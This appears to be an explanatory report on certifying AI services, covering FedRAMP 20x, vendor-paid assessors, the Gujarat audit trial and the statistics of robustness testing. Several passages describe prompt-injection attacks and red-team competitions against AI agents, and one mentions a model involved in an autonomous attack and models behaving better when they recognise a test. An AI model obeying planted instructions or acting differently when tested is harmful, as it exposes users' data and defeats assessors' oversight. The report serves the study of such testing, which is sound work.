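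The written security plan also did not mention that Microsoft used engineers in China to service sensitive cloud systems, including GCC High. The Justice Department bars people who are not US citizens from helping to maintain its systems unless it grants a waiver. Its officials learned about the engineers from ProPublica's reporting in 2025. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about the arrangement before 2020, and it has since ended the practice.

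### FedRAMP 20x

In March 2025, GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. Instead of writing a description of how it meets each control, a provider reports on "Key Security Indicators", using automated checks where possible. For example, software could check every employee's account each day and list those without a second login step. Agencies' own software can read the results, which addresses GAO's complaint about PDFs.

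An automated check covers only the parts of a system that the provider has set it to examine. If Microsoft lacked a complete map of data routes through GCC High, an automated check could have shown that every known route was encrypted but missed the others. Someone independent therefore has to examine the checks themselves. In a review of its second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) noted that applications moved faster when the assessor had reviewed the provider's checking code. It also reported that assessors were unsure how deeply and widely to test, which could lead to the same inconsistency providers had described to GAO.

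The redesign also removes the agency sponsor. According to the assessment firm Schellman, FedRAMP itself now certifies every 20x service. Since May 2026 FedRAMP has called its own approval "certification" and used classes instead of impact levels. Class A is a new entry level, and classes B, C and D roughly match the old low, moderate and high levels. Dropping the sponsor should make a repeat of the GCC High case less likely, because FedRAMP can refuse a service before any agency depends on it.

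The third aim is speed. GSA expects most 20x reviews to take weeks instead of months or years, according to ExecutiveGov. In the year to September 2025, FedRAMP completed a record 144 authorisations and cleared its backlog. Only 12 services had pilot authorisations under 20x by then, so most of the 144 must have come through the older procedure. If 24 employees each worked 1,800 hours a year and did nothing else, they would have

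24 × 1,800 ÷ 144 = 300 hours

for each authorisation at that rate. The first GCC High team spent 480 hours without getting past email. Most services are much simpler than GCC High, contractors may do some of the work and automated evidence should save time. But people who have worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp.

The results so far are mostly counts:

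| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| First pilot, low impact | 26 submissions, 12 authorisations by September 2025 |
| Second pilot, moderate impact | 14 qualifying submissions, first authorisations on 6 March 2026, six more providers by 27 April |
| Full scheme, by 3 November 2026 | Seven Class A certifications, one Class C, none in B or D |

The Class C certification went to the AI search company Perplexity. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, reported that nearly 100 more products had started the process. These numbers measure how many services get through and how fast, not whether 20x finds more security problems than the procedure it replaces.

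Agencies could also become dependent again, this time on services certified in the pilots. FedRAMP says agencies already use these services widely, although it lacks the data to show this. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the new rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027. If a popular AI service then fails to meet them, withdrawing its certification could be as disruptive as rejecting GCC High would have been.

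The FedRAMP Marketplace now shows buyers some warning signs. In July it began to show which products are under a corrective action plan, and in October it began to mark pilot certifications, according to FedRAMP's log of website changes (2026). But in July it also stopped showing the public how often agencies had reused each authorisation, which would have been a good indication of how much they depended on a product.

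### What certification covers in an AI service

In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritising conversational AI for everyday use by federal workers. To qualify, a service needed demand from agencies, a place on GSA's purchasing schedule and the ability to meet the pilot requirements within two months (GSA, 2025). FedRAMP's published criteria include features that large organisations want, such as single sign-on and role-based access (FedRAMP, 2025). FedRAMP added ChatGPT to the priority list that September. By November 2026 ChatGPT had a pilot Class C certification and Gemini for Government had a pilot Class B, while an Anthropic product was going through the process.

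Certification gives an agency evidence about the service around the model. In its guidance for the first pilot, FedRAMP asked providers to explain how agencies should configure user identities, access rights, logs and connections to other software. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the 2026 rules also require a quarterly report listing security incidents, changes to the service and vulnerabilities the provider has decided to accept. This information would help the benefits agency judge whether a stranger could log in to its assistant, or whether anyone would notice an employee downloading 10,000 files.

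It would not help the agency judge the assistant's answers. In a 2024 draft framework for prioritizing new technologies, FedRAMP wrote that the process "does not certify the nature or quality of the functionality" of a service. The draft allowed for extra requirements, such as performance measures, but FedRAMP removed the framework's web page in January 2025 under an executive order from President Trump. Under the current rules on quarterly reports, a provider could correctly report every incident and vulnerability even if its model made up the benefit rate in one answer out of ten.

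Certification therefore provides no evidence that the assistant is honest. It covers only part of controllability, because access controls can determine who may change the assistant's settings or switch it off, but not whether the assistant stops halfway through a task when told to. It is less clear how much certification shows about robustness. If someone found that hidden text in an uploaded document made the assistant disclose a file, the provider might well report this as a vulnerability, but the agency would still not know how many similar attacks would work.

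Vendors have no strong reason to explain this distinction. Perplexity announced its certification as another step in its commitment to giving public servants accurate technology. A security certification is not evidence of a commitment to accuracy, though the company may well be committed to it.

### Changing the model after certification

FedRAMP has replaced most requests for approval of significant changes with notices. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the rules for services in Classes B, C and D:

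| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Regular fixes and security patches | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing agencies' data to new services | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | A new AI feature that trains on agencies' data | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again afterwards |
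| Change of class | Moving from Class B to Class C | Get a new assessment |

The provider decides which type applies and keeps records that FedRAMP can ask to see. FedRAMP can require advance approval only under a corrective action plan or another agreement with the provider. In a February post, FedRAMP (2026) said it wanted to reduce the burden on agencies and give them the latest capabilities without undue delay.

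For ordinary software, this is a sensible solution to the dilemma Common Criteria customers face, because a provider can install a security patch and remain certified. The patched program does the same job as before, so most of the old test results still apply. But a new AI model may answer every question differently. Under the rules, the provider should check after an adaptive change that existing functions still work and the configuration is secure, but it does not have to test the new model for invented answers or resistance to manipulation.

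If the benefits assistant answers 5,000 questions each business day and the provider treats a switch to a new model as an adaptive change, the assistant could give 50,000 answers before the notice is due. An agency that can choose its model could stay on the old one while it tests the new one, if the old one remains available. The rules' examples mention adding a model but not withdrawing one or changing the default, so the provider has to classify those changes itself. It could plausibly treat a regular filter adjustment as routine and not notify anyone.

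In August 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP had already authorised. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack weeks earlier. The attack did not weaken ChatGPT's logins or encryption, so the evidence behind the authorisation could still have been accurate. An agency that wanted to give a new model access to its own systems needed separate evidence that the model would stay within its limits.

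## Who chooses and pays the assessor

Microsoft chose and paid the firms that assessed GCC High. Vendors do the same in most FedRAMP and Common Criteria evaluations, and a government body is supposed to keep the assessors strict. Economists have explained fairly well why this supervision tends to fail, and researchers have tested an alternative in a large field experiment in India.

### Why leniency pays

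When buyers cannot judge quality, good products can disappear from the market. Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation* illustrates this with the economist George Akerlof's imaginary town, where 100 used cars are for sale. Half are reliable and worth $2,000 each, and half are "lemons" worth $1,000. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they offer no more than the average, $1,500. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, the price drops towards $1,000, and almost every car left on the market is a lemon. An agency buying an AI benefits assistant has a similar problem, because it cannot see how often each product makes up a benefit rate.

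A certificate can repair such a market if a good vendor can get it more cheaply than a bad one. Vendor-paid assessment works against this condition:

1. The vendor looks for a laboratory that works quickly and asks few questions.
2. Laboratories compete for vendors, because vendors pay the fees.
3. A strict laboratory loses customers to lenient ones.
4. The certificate looks the same whichever laboratory did the work, so buyers do not reward strictness.

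Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, report that laboratories with high standards did complain of losing business.

The authority's main weapon is the laboratory's licence. Suppose a vendor will take its business elsewhere if its product fails, which would cost the laboratory $500,000 in future profit, and that the licence is worth $10 million to the laboratory. From a purely financial point of view, leniency pays unless the chance of losing the licence over this product is more than

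500,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 5%.

Anderson and Fuloria knew of no Common Criteria laboratory that had lost its licence, even after flaws turned up in products it had evaluated. Murdoch and colleagues still knew of none in 2012.

Authorities have their own reasons not to challenge an assessor's result. In the late 1990s Britain and Germany thought that France's proposals for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel, were insecure. The French side wrote a protection profile that suited French industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government accepted the result, even though this made roads somewhat less safe, rather than challenge it and undermine confidence in its own laboratories.

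Vendors with something to hide may also want a certificate more than others do. Moore's lecture slides, *Economics*, cite Ben Edelman's research on TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites. Of the sites with the seal, 5.4% distributed spam or malware, about twice the 2.5% rate among all sites. TRUSTe was an industry scheme without government backing, so the figures illustrate the risk of weak certificates but are not an estimate for Common Criteria.

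### The terminal that nobody certified

The Ingenico i3300, a card terminal that researchers defeated with a paperclip, had less supervision than buyers probably assumed. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it, but Murdoch and colleagues found that no government body with the power to issue Common Criteria certificates had taken part. APACS, the British banks' trade association, ran the approvals itself. It called the devices "Common Criteria evaluated", but vendors still described them as certified.

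According to the protection profile, tampering with a terminal should have cost a criminal at least $25,000. APACS kept the evaluation results and the laboratory's name confidential, so nobody outside could question the laboratory's work or ask the authority to withdraw its licence. GCHQ, the British agency that oversaw the laboratories, said it was not responsible because nobody had applied for a certificate. Criminals were attacking the terminal in similar ways before the researchers published their findings.

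The same confusion could easily arise with AI. A vendor may correctly state that an accredited firm tested its assistant, and a buyer may take this to mean that a public authority approved it. A public register of certificates helps only if buyers look the product up.

### The Gujarat experiment

Most of the evidence so far is theory and individual cases. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator.

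The system had most of the usual safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a certificate, renewed every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

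The researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one group the old system continued. In the other they made four changes:

- they assigned auditors to factories at random;
- they paid each auditor 45,000 rupees per factory from a central fund;
- engineering colleges measured the pollution again, unannounced, for a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
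- in the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks.

Under the last rule, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

False reporting was very common under the old system. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors put 73% of the readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, where only 19% of the re-checks fell. Across all pollutants, 56% of readings were truly within the limits and auditors reported about 85%, a gap of 28.8 percentage points. The reforms reduced the gap by 23.4 points, which left

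28.8 − 23.4 = 5.4 percentage points.

This is a reduction of about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the reduction did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but this result is less certain. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, because truthful reports changed behaviour where the regulator acted on them. It used its severest measures, such as cutting off the electricity, in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded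 the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where a factory exceeded it by less than half.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot say which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it helped, but every auditor in the reformed group started receiving it at the same time. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor with higher pay can keep the extra money without auditing more carefully, and an auditor who faces re-checks but still depends on factories for work has a reason to stay lenient.

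The regulator evidently found the results convincing. Its 2015 guidelines made random assignment compulsory, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and it also adopted a predetermined fee, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The trial lasted only two years, so it could not rule out that auditors and re-checkers would eventually collude.

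### How far the result carries over to AI

The finding about incentives probably applies well to AI assessors. Those who depend on vendors for work have the same reason to please their clients as Gujarat's auditors did. Renewable certificates and limits on repeat business did not keep those auditors honest.

Re-checks are harder to transfer. The engineering colleges could take a sample from the same pipe with the same equipment. A second AI laboratory could rerun the first one's questions on the same version of the benefits assistant, and this would be a good way to catch invented results. If an assessor falsified ten reports and the authority re-checked a random 20% of all reports, the chance of catching at least one would be about

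1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

But there is no agreed way to measure honesty. If the questions are a poor test of whether the assistant makes things up, both laboratories will get the same misleading result. Paying assessors for agreement with the re-check could also discourage better tests, because an assessor who tried one would get different results and lose the bonus.

Random assignment needs enough assessors to choose from. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms for a few hundred similar factories. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full time to assess the most advanced AI. Apollo Research, with about 15 to 20 staff, concentrates on deception, while SecureBio assesses biological risks, so it would make no sense to choose between them at random. Only two or three organisations can test for deception, so a developer would have a good chance of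 guessing which one would be drawn. Random assignment could work much better for ordinary products such as the benefits assistant, which more firms can test. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit complicated AI systems.

### Who lets the assessor in

An assessor needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or its training records, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could take a sample from the outlet pipe. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". Developers negotiate terms separately with each assessor, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can influence the timing and scope of an assessment and what the assessor publishes. If an assessor embarrasses a developer, the developer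 may refuse it access to the next model.

A publicly funded assessor doesn't depend on developers for fees, but it still depends on them for access to their models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year from the government, and it has usually tested leading models before their release. When OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models in September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI might not get to test them. The White House had asked the companies to withhold the models from AISI because, according to Politico, it wanted US authorities to examine them first. Reuters reported in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

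The companies reportedly did not object, and Kommersant wrote that Anthropic limited AISI's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1. Less than three weeks later, the White House reversed its decision. Citing the Telegraph, the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that developers could again give Britain early access.

The episode was short, and most of what is known about it comes from unnamed officials. It is poor evidence that the companies wanted to avoid scrutiny, since their own government had asked them to wait. But if Britain had kept an approved list that required an AISI test, it could not have added these models until the US government agreed. Any country that lists foreign models has this problem unless it can make access for testing a condition of sale and is prepared to go without the product.

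Even an assessor with good access may have little effect. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, collected 449 evaluation reports and looked for public signs that companies had acted on them. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk, companies had documented no specific and proportionate response linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider group of 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

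The 86% would include developers that quietly fixed a problem or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, so it does not mean that companies ignored 154 risks. Developers did fix some problems that government institutes found before release. But an authority that relies on outside tests needs to know which problems were fixed, and companies mostly do not disclose this. Most AI evaluators can only publish a report, unlike Gujarat's regulator, which could close a factory.

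### Accrediting and licensing assessors

Several governments have focused first on the quality of the assessors. *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026) describes a programme that Singapore's AI Verify Foundation planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026. The foundation, which belongs to the government's media and technology regulator, would assess testing firms against a common standard and list those that passed. It had already run a trial scheme that tested 30 AI applications from 14 sectors. Some of the tests were for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of a system.

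Accreditation should keep out firms that do not know how to run such a test, but it does not change who pays them. Gujarat's auditors were also certified, and the companies they audited still paid them. One benefit the foundation offers accredited firms is the chance to meet potential customers, who are the companies whose systems they will test.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies selling AI assurance in Britain, which includes testing, auditing and related advice. The market was worth £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and the government hopes for £18.8 billion by 2035, but independent third-party firms are still a fairly small part of it. An official mark for competent assessors would help buyers choose among so many unfamiliar companies. The argument against certifying assessors now is that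 the tests are new, so an official standard could commit everybody to methods that soon go out of date. The cost of meeting the standard could also drive out small firms in a field that already has too few specialists.

American politicians have a similar disagreement over whether evaluators should need a licence. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would not require one. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The best reason for a licence is that an authority can take it away. Without one, a developer can hire the most accommodating firm it can find, and the firm risks only its reputation. But a licensing office might take years to approve anyone while models change every few months, and a government that controls the licences can put pressure on evaluators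 it dislikes. At the state level, California lets developers design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the power to verify developers' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) concludes that the state needs to strengthen its system of outside assessment.

Anderson and Fuloria think that regulating certifiers is very likely a bad idea, largely because Common Criteria authorities never punished anyone. That record could also support stricter regulation. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the US body that supervises the accountants of listed companies. This power would do little to counter the vendor's influence unless the authority were willing to use it against one of the few assessors it has.

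### Other remedies

The main alternatives change who does the assessment, who pays for it or who suffers when it is wrong.

| Remedy | What it improves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public assessors | No fees from vendors | Delays, political pressure, refusal of access |
| Random assignment | Vendors cannot shop for a lenient assessor | Too few specialists to choose from |
| Pooled fees | Pay does not depend on the result | A fee too low for proper work |
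| Licensing | Minimum competence and a threat of exclusion | An authority that never withdraws a licence |
| Liability | Whoever bears the loss wants a real test | Powerful parties shift the loss to others |

Public assessors are the oldest of these arrangements in computer security. Under the Orange Book, the US standard that preceded Common Criteria, National Security Agency engineers examined products themselves. Evaluations often took two to three years, by which time the products were well behind the rest of the market. Governments turned to commercial laboratories to cut costs and get more products evaluated, and achieved at least the second aim. A public AI assessor with the same delays would certify models after their developers had withdrawn them.

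With pooled fees, assessors remain private but clients no longer pay them directly. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of money, including an industry levy, a regulator-run fund, and insurers, but consider the evidence too thin to recommend one. Gujarat does not show which source would work best, because the researchers raised the money for the central fund and the factories paid nothing. Companies paying a levy would presumably lobby to keep it low, and Gujarat's old system shows what auditors do when the fee does not cover the work.

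Insurers have a better record than most of those who pay assessors. Underwriters' Laboratories, founded by William Merrill in 1894, tested fire doors and extinguishers for insurance companies, which lost money if a door burned through. An insurer that covered the benefits agency against leaks of claimants' files would similarly want to know how easily the assistant leaks them. This arrangement works only if insurers are willing to cover AI, and they have much less experience of its failures than of fires.

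Liability can make the buyer care about the quality of the test. Anderson and Fuloria favour leaving certification of industrial control systems to the companies that run the plants, because those companies lose production when a system fails and know enough to question an assessor. The oil company Shell agreed to push for one private certificate in its purchasing. ABB, an industrial supplier, funded Fuloria's research, and the argument suits the interests of large companies, but it is plausible for a refinery.

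It fits the benefits agency less well, because the claimant suffers most if the assistant leaks a file. British banks had a similar arrangement with card payments. They treated a correct PIN as evidence that the customer had been careless or dishonest, and relied on certificates to defend the system in disputes. Card fraud rose by half in three years. A law that made the agency or its vendor compensate claimants would give whichever was liable a stronger reason to pay for a demanding assessment. The compensation would need a limit, though, because when the EU made owners of certified electronic signature devices liable for practically anything signed with them, hardly anybody bought one.

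Most of these remedies need new laws or new institutions, but an authority could add re-checks to an existing scheme fairly quickly. If it listed 50 assistants and repeated a fifth of the assessments at $300,000 each, the low estimate for a limited audit, it would spend

50 × 0.2 × 300,000 = $3 million,

compared with $15 million for the original assessments. Repeating only the most important tests would cost less. The authority would have to choose the re-checkers itself and pay them from its own budget, as vendors would otherwise have the same influence over the second assessment as over the first.

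## What tests can show about robustness

Even an honest and well-paid assessor can report only what happened in the tests. Suppose an assessor asks the benefits assistant for other people's records 3,000 times, in many different ways, and the assistant never discloses one. This is good evidence about how it handles similar requests, and simple statistics can measure how strong that evidence is. It is much weaker evidence about how the assistant would respond to an attacker, who looks for requests the assessor did not try.

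### What a clean test proves

If the assistant discloses a record with probability p each time, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor wants the largest p that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) derives this "rule of three" by taking logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The medical article *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who may otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because it has not yet harmed a patient.

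After 3,000 trials without a disclosure, the assessor can be 95% confident that the disclosure rate is below 0.1%. To certify a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the assessor would need about three million such trials. Software could run that many, but somebody would have to produce three million requests that differed in substance.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the certificate covers. If the 3,000 trials were 100 questions in 30 wordings each, and the wording made no difference, the assessor would effectively have run only 100 trials, and the bound would be 3%. The rule also assumes that the assistant does not behave better because it recognises the test.

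Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 contains a real example. The company tested whether instructions planted in web pages could take control of the model while it used a browser. There were 110 scenarios with ten attempts in each, and with the strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. If all the attempts were independent, the bound is

3 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 0.27%,

but if each scenario counts only once, it is

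3 ÷ 110 ≈ 2.7%.

The second figure is safer because successful attempts tend to cluster in the same scenarios. With the safeguards off, 29 attempts succeeded, all in the same 10 scenarios. If the successes had been independent, they would have been spread over about 26. Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, which Anthropic had developed against an older model.

An authority that demands a perfect score will reject many good products. An assistant with a true rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, would still disclose at least one record in 3,000 trials with probability

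1 − 0.9995³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 78%.

If vendors can repeat a test of 3,000 trials until they pass with no failures, a product with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing each time and about a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries. A certificate should therefore report every run. The authority could also allow a few failures in a larger test, since a single failure in 3,000 trials raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate only from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

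### Why an attacker changes the calculation

A rate of 0.1% sounds low to an agency that thinks about one request at a time. But someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A script can send 1,000 requests in an afternoon. The agency could block accounts after a few suspicious requests. This might help more than using a somewhat better model, but an attacker may have many accounts.

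Real attack attempts are not independent of one another. Attackers improve their chances by learning from failures. But some targets resist nearly everything, so further attempts may achieve little. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported how often prompt injections, or hidden instructions, succeeded in a test by the security company Gray Swan.

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
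|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Extrapolating from the single attempt would have been about right for ten attempts and far too pessimistic for 100. The assessor therefore has to measure success at the number of attempts that matters to the buyer.

Robustness also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A certificate based on the coding result would be accurate but would mislead an agency whose assistant clicks through web forms.

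### Proved robustness for image classifiers

For some narrow systems, an assessor can rule out every attack of a certain kind, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to do this for programs that sort pictures into classes. Suppose the benefits agency uses such a program to sort scanned letters into claims, appeals and medical certificates. Randomised smoothing works as follows:

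1. Make thousands of copies of the scan and add random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and choose the class that gets the most votes.
3. Calculate from the votes how much anyone could alter the scan without changing the result.

The limit in the third step is the radius

R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up. To be safe, the assessor uses a low estimate of p_A and a high estimate of p_B. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then

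R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

R is an ordinary geometric distance (the ℓ2 norm), calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker could alter a single value by up to 0.64. Spread evenly over a scan with 150,000 values, the same distance allows a change of only 0.0017 in each, less than half of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

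The probabilities are estimated from a sample of noisy copies, so *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes the guarantee as probabilistic. The rule of three works well here because the assessor generates the noise and the copies are independent. If all 3,000 copies are classed as appeals, p_A is at least 99.9% with 95% confidence and p_B is at most 0.1%, which gives a radius of about 1.55. The theorem then covers every change within that radius, no matter how an attacker chooses it.

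Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of the images against any change smaller than 0.5. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later improvements, made through better training, which increased the radius, and through methods that allow larger changes in some directions than in others. It also lists results showing limits on what smoothing can achieve. More noise can increase the radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. The classifier also has to run thousands of times for each answer.

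### Why the proof does not cover rephrased requests

A language model also turns its input into numbers, so a mathematician could calculate a radius for it. But an attacker rewords a request rather than making a small numerical change. "Show me Maria Lopez's file" and "I'm covering for her caseworker, what do we have on Lopez?" ask for the same thing but share almost no words. They also differ in length, so there is no natural way to compare them number by number. Conversely, a tiny edit, such as adding the word "not", can reverse a request's meaning.

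One could try to prove something about a fixed list of synonyms instead. If each word in a 20-word request has five alternatives, there are

6²⁰ ≈ 3.7 million billion versions,

and a proof that covered all of them would be impressive. It would still leave out every request with a different sentence structure, and an attacker who can upload a document can add whole pages of text.

A correct answer is also harder to define for the assistant than for the sorting program. A scanned appeal belongs in one class, but the assistant can answer a question in many acceptable ways, and somebody has to decide whether a hint about Lopez's illness counts as disclosure. The vendor could honestly advertise a proved bound for the program that sorts the letters, but not for the assistant that reads them.

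### Public competitions

The best evidence of how robust language models are comes from people who try hard to break them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported on a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents had success rates close to 100% across models and tasks.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition, which Gray Swan ran with several developers, AISI and its American counterpart. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They planted text in emails, files and web pages to make an agent do something harmful. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also gave the user no sign of it. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants would not all target a famous one.

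The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all 37. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

These much lower rates are not comparable with the earlier 100%, because the later competition divided successes by all attempts, including people's first clumsy efforts. The 3.2% also does not predict how often attacks would succeed in real use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which made their task easier than a real attacker's, but they could not adapt their attack over several turns. Most models ran without extended reasoning, which may have made them weaker. The results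 are more useful for comparing models, although participants did not divide their effort evenly among them.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, but those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. An authority that tested Opus 4.5 only with attacks collected from Qwen would have given it a perfect score, even though people had broken it in 13 scenarios.

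### Newer models and stronger attackers

Gray Swan keeps repeating the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. From the attacks in the first rounds of 2026, the company built a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in those competitions, because attackers often tailor their attacks to the models they face. In September it published these success rates:

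| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 came out less than three months after Fable 5, so a buyer could reasonably conclude that resistance to known attacks was improving fast.

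Attacks that adapt to the model produce different results. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, Shade, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The company later trained a stronger version and ran it on the same scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' reasoning switched on.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, extra safeguards on |
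|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Opus 5 itself did not change between tests. Its failure rate rose 34-fold because the attacker improved, and it went from more robust than Fable 5.1 to less robust. Anthropic reasonably regards the new test as a stress test rather than a prediction, since Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it then attacked. Even so, a certificate listing Opus 5's failure rate as 2.68% without naming the attacker would have been close to useless once a stronger attacker existed.

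The Fable 5.1 result also shows why the assessor has to test the whole system. When a filter flags a request as possible hacking, the service passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successes against "Fable 5.1" came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The rule of three does not apply to those 2,826 requests, because the filter had already removed the ones it rated most suspicious.

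Even specialists can be wrong about what they tested. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used the models' reasoning.

A newer model can do worse on some measures. When Anthropic sent its models plainly harmful requests without a system prompt (a set of standing instructions), Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% of them and the newer Fable 5.1 to 94.67%. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its own website, Fable 5.1 reached 99.53%. An agency that replaces that prompt with its own cannot rely on the higher figure.

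OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they cover only one kind of misuse.

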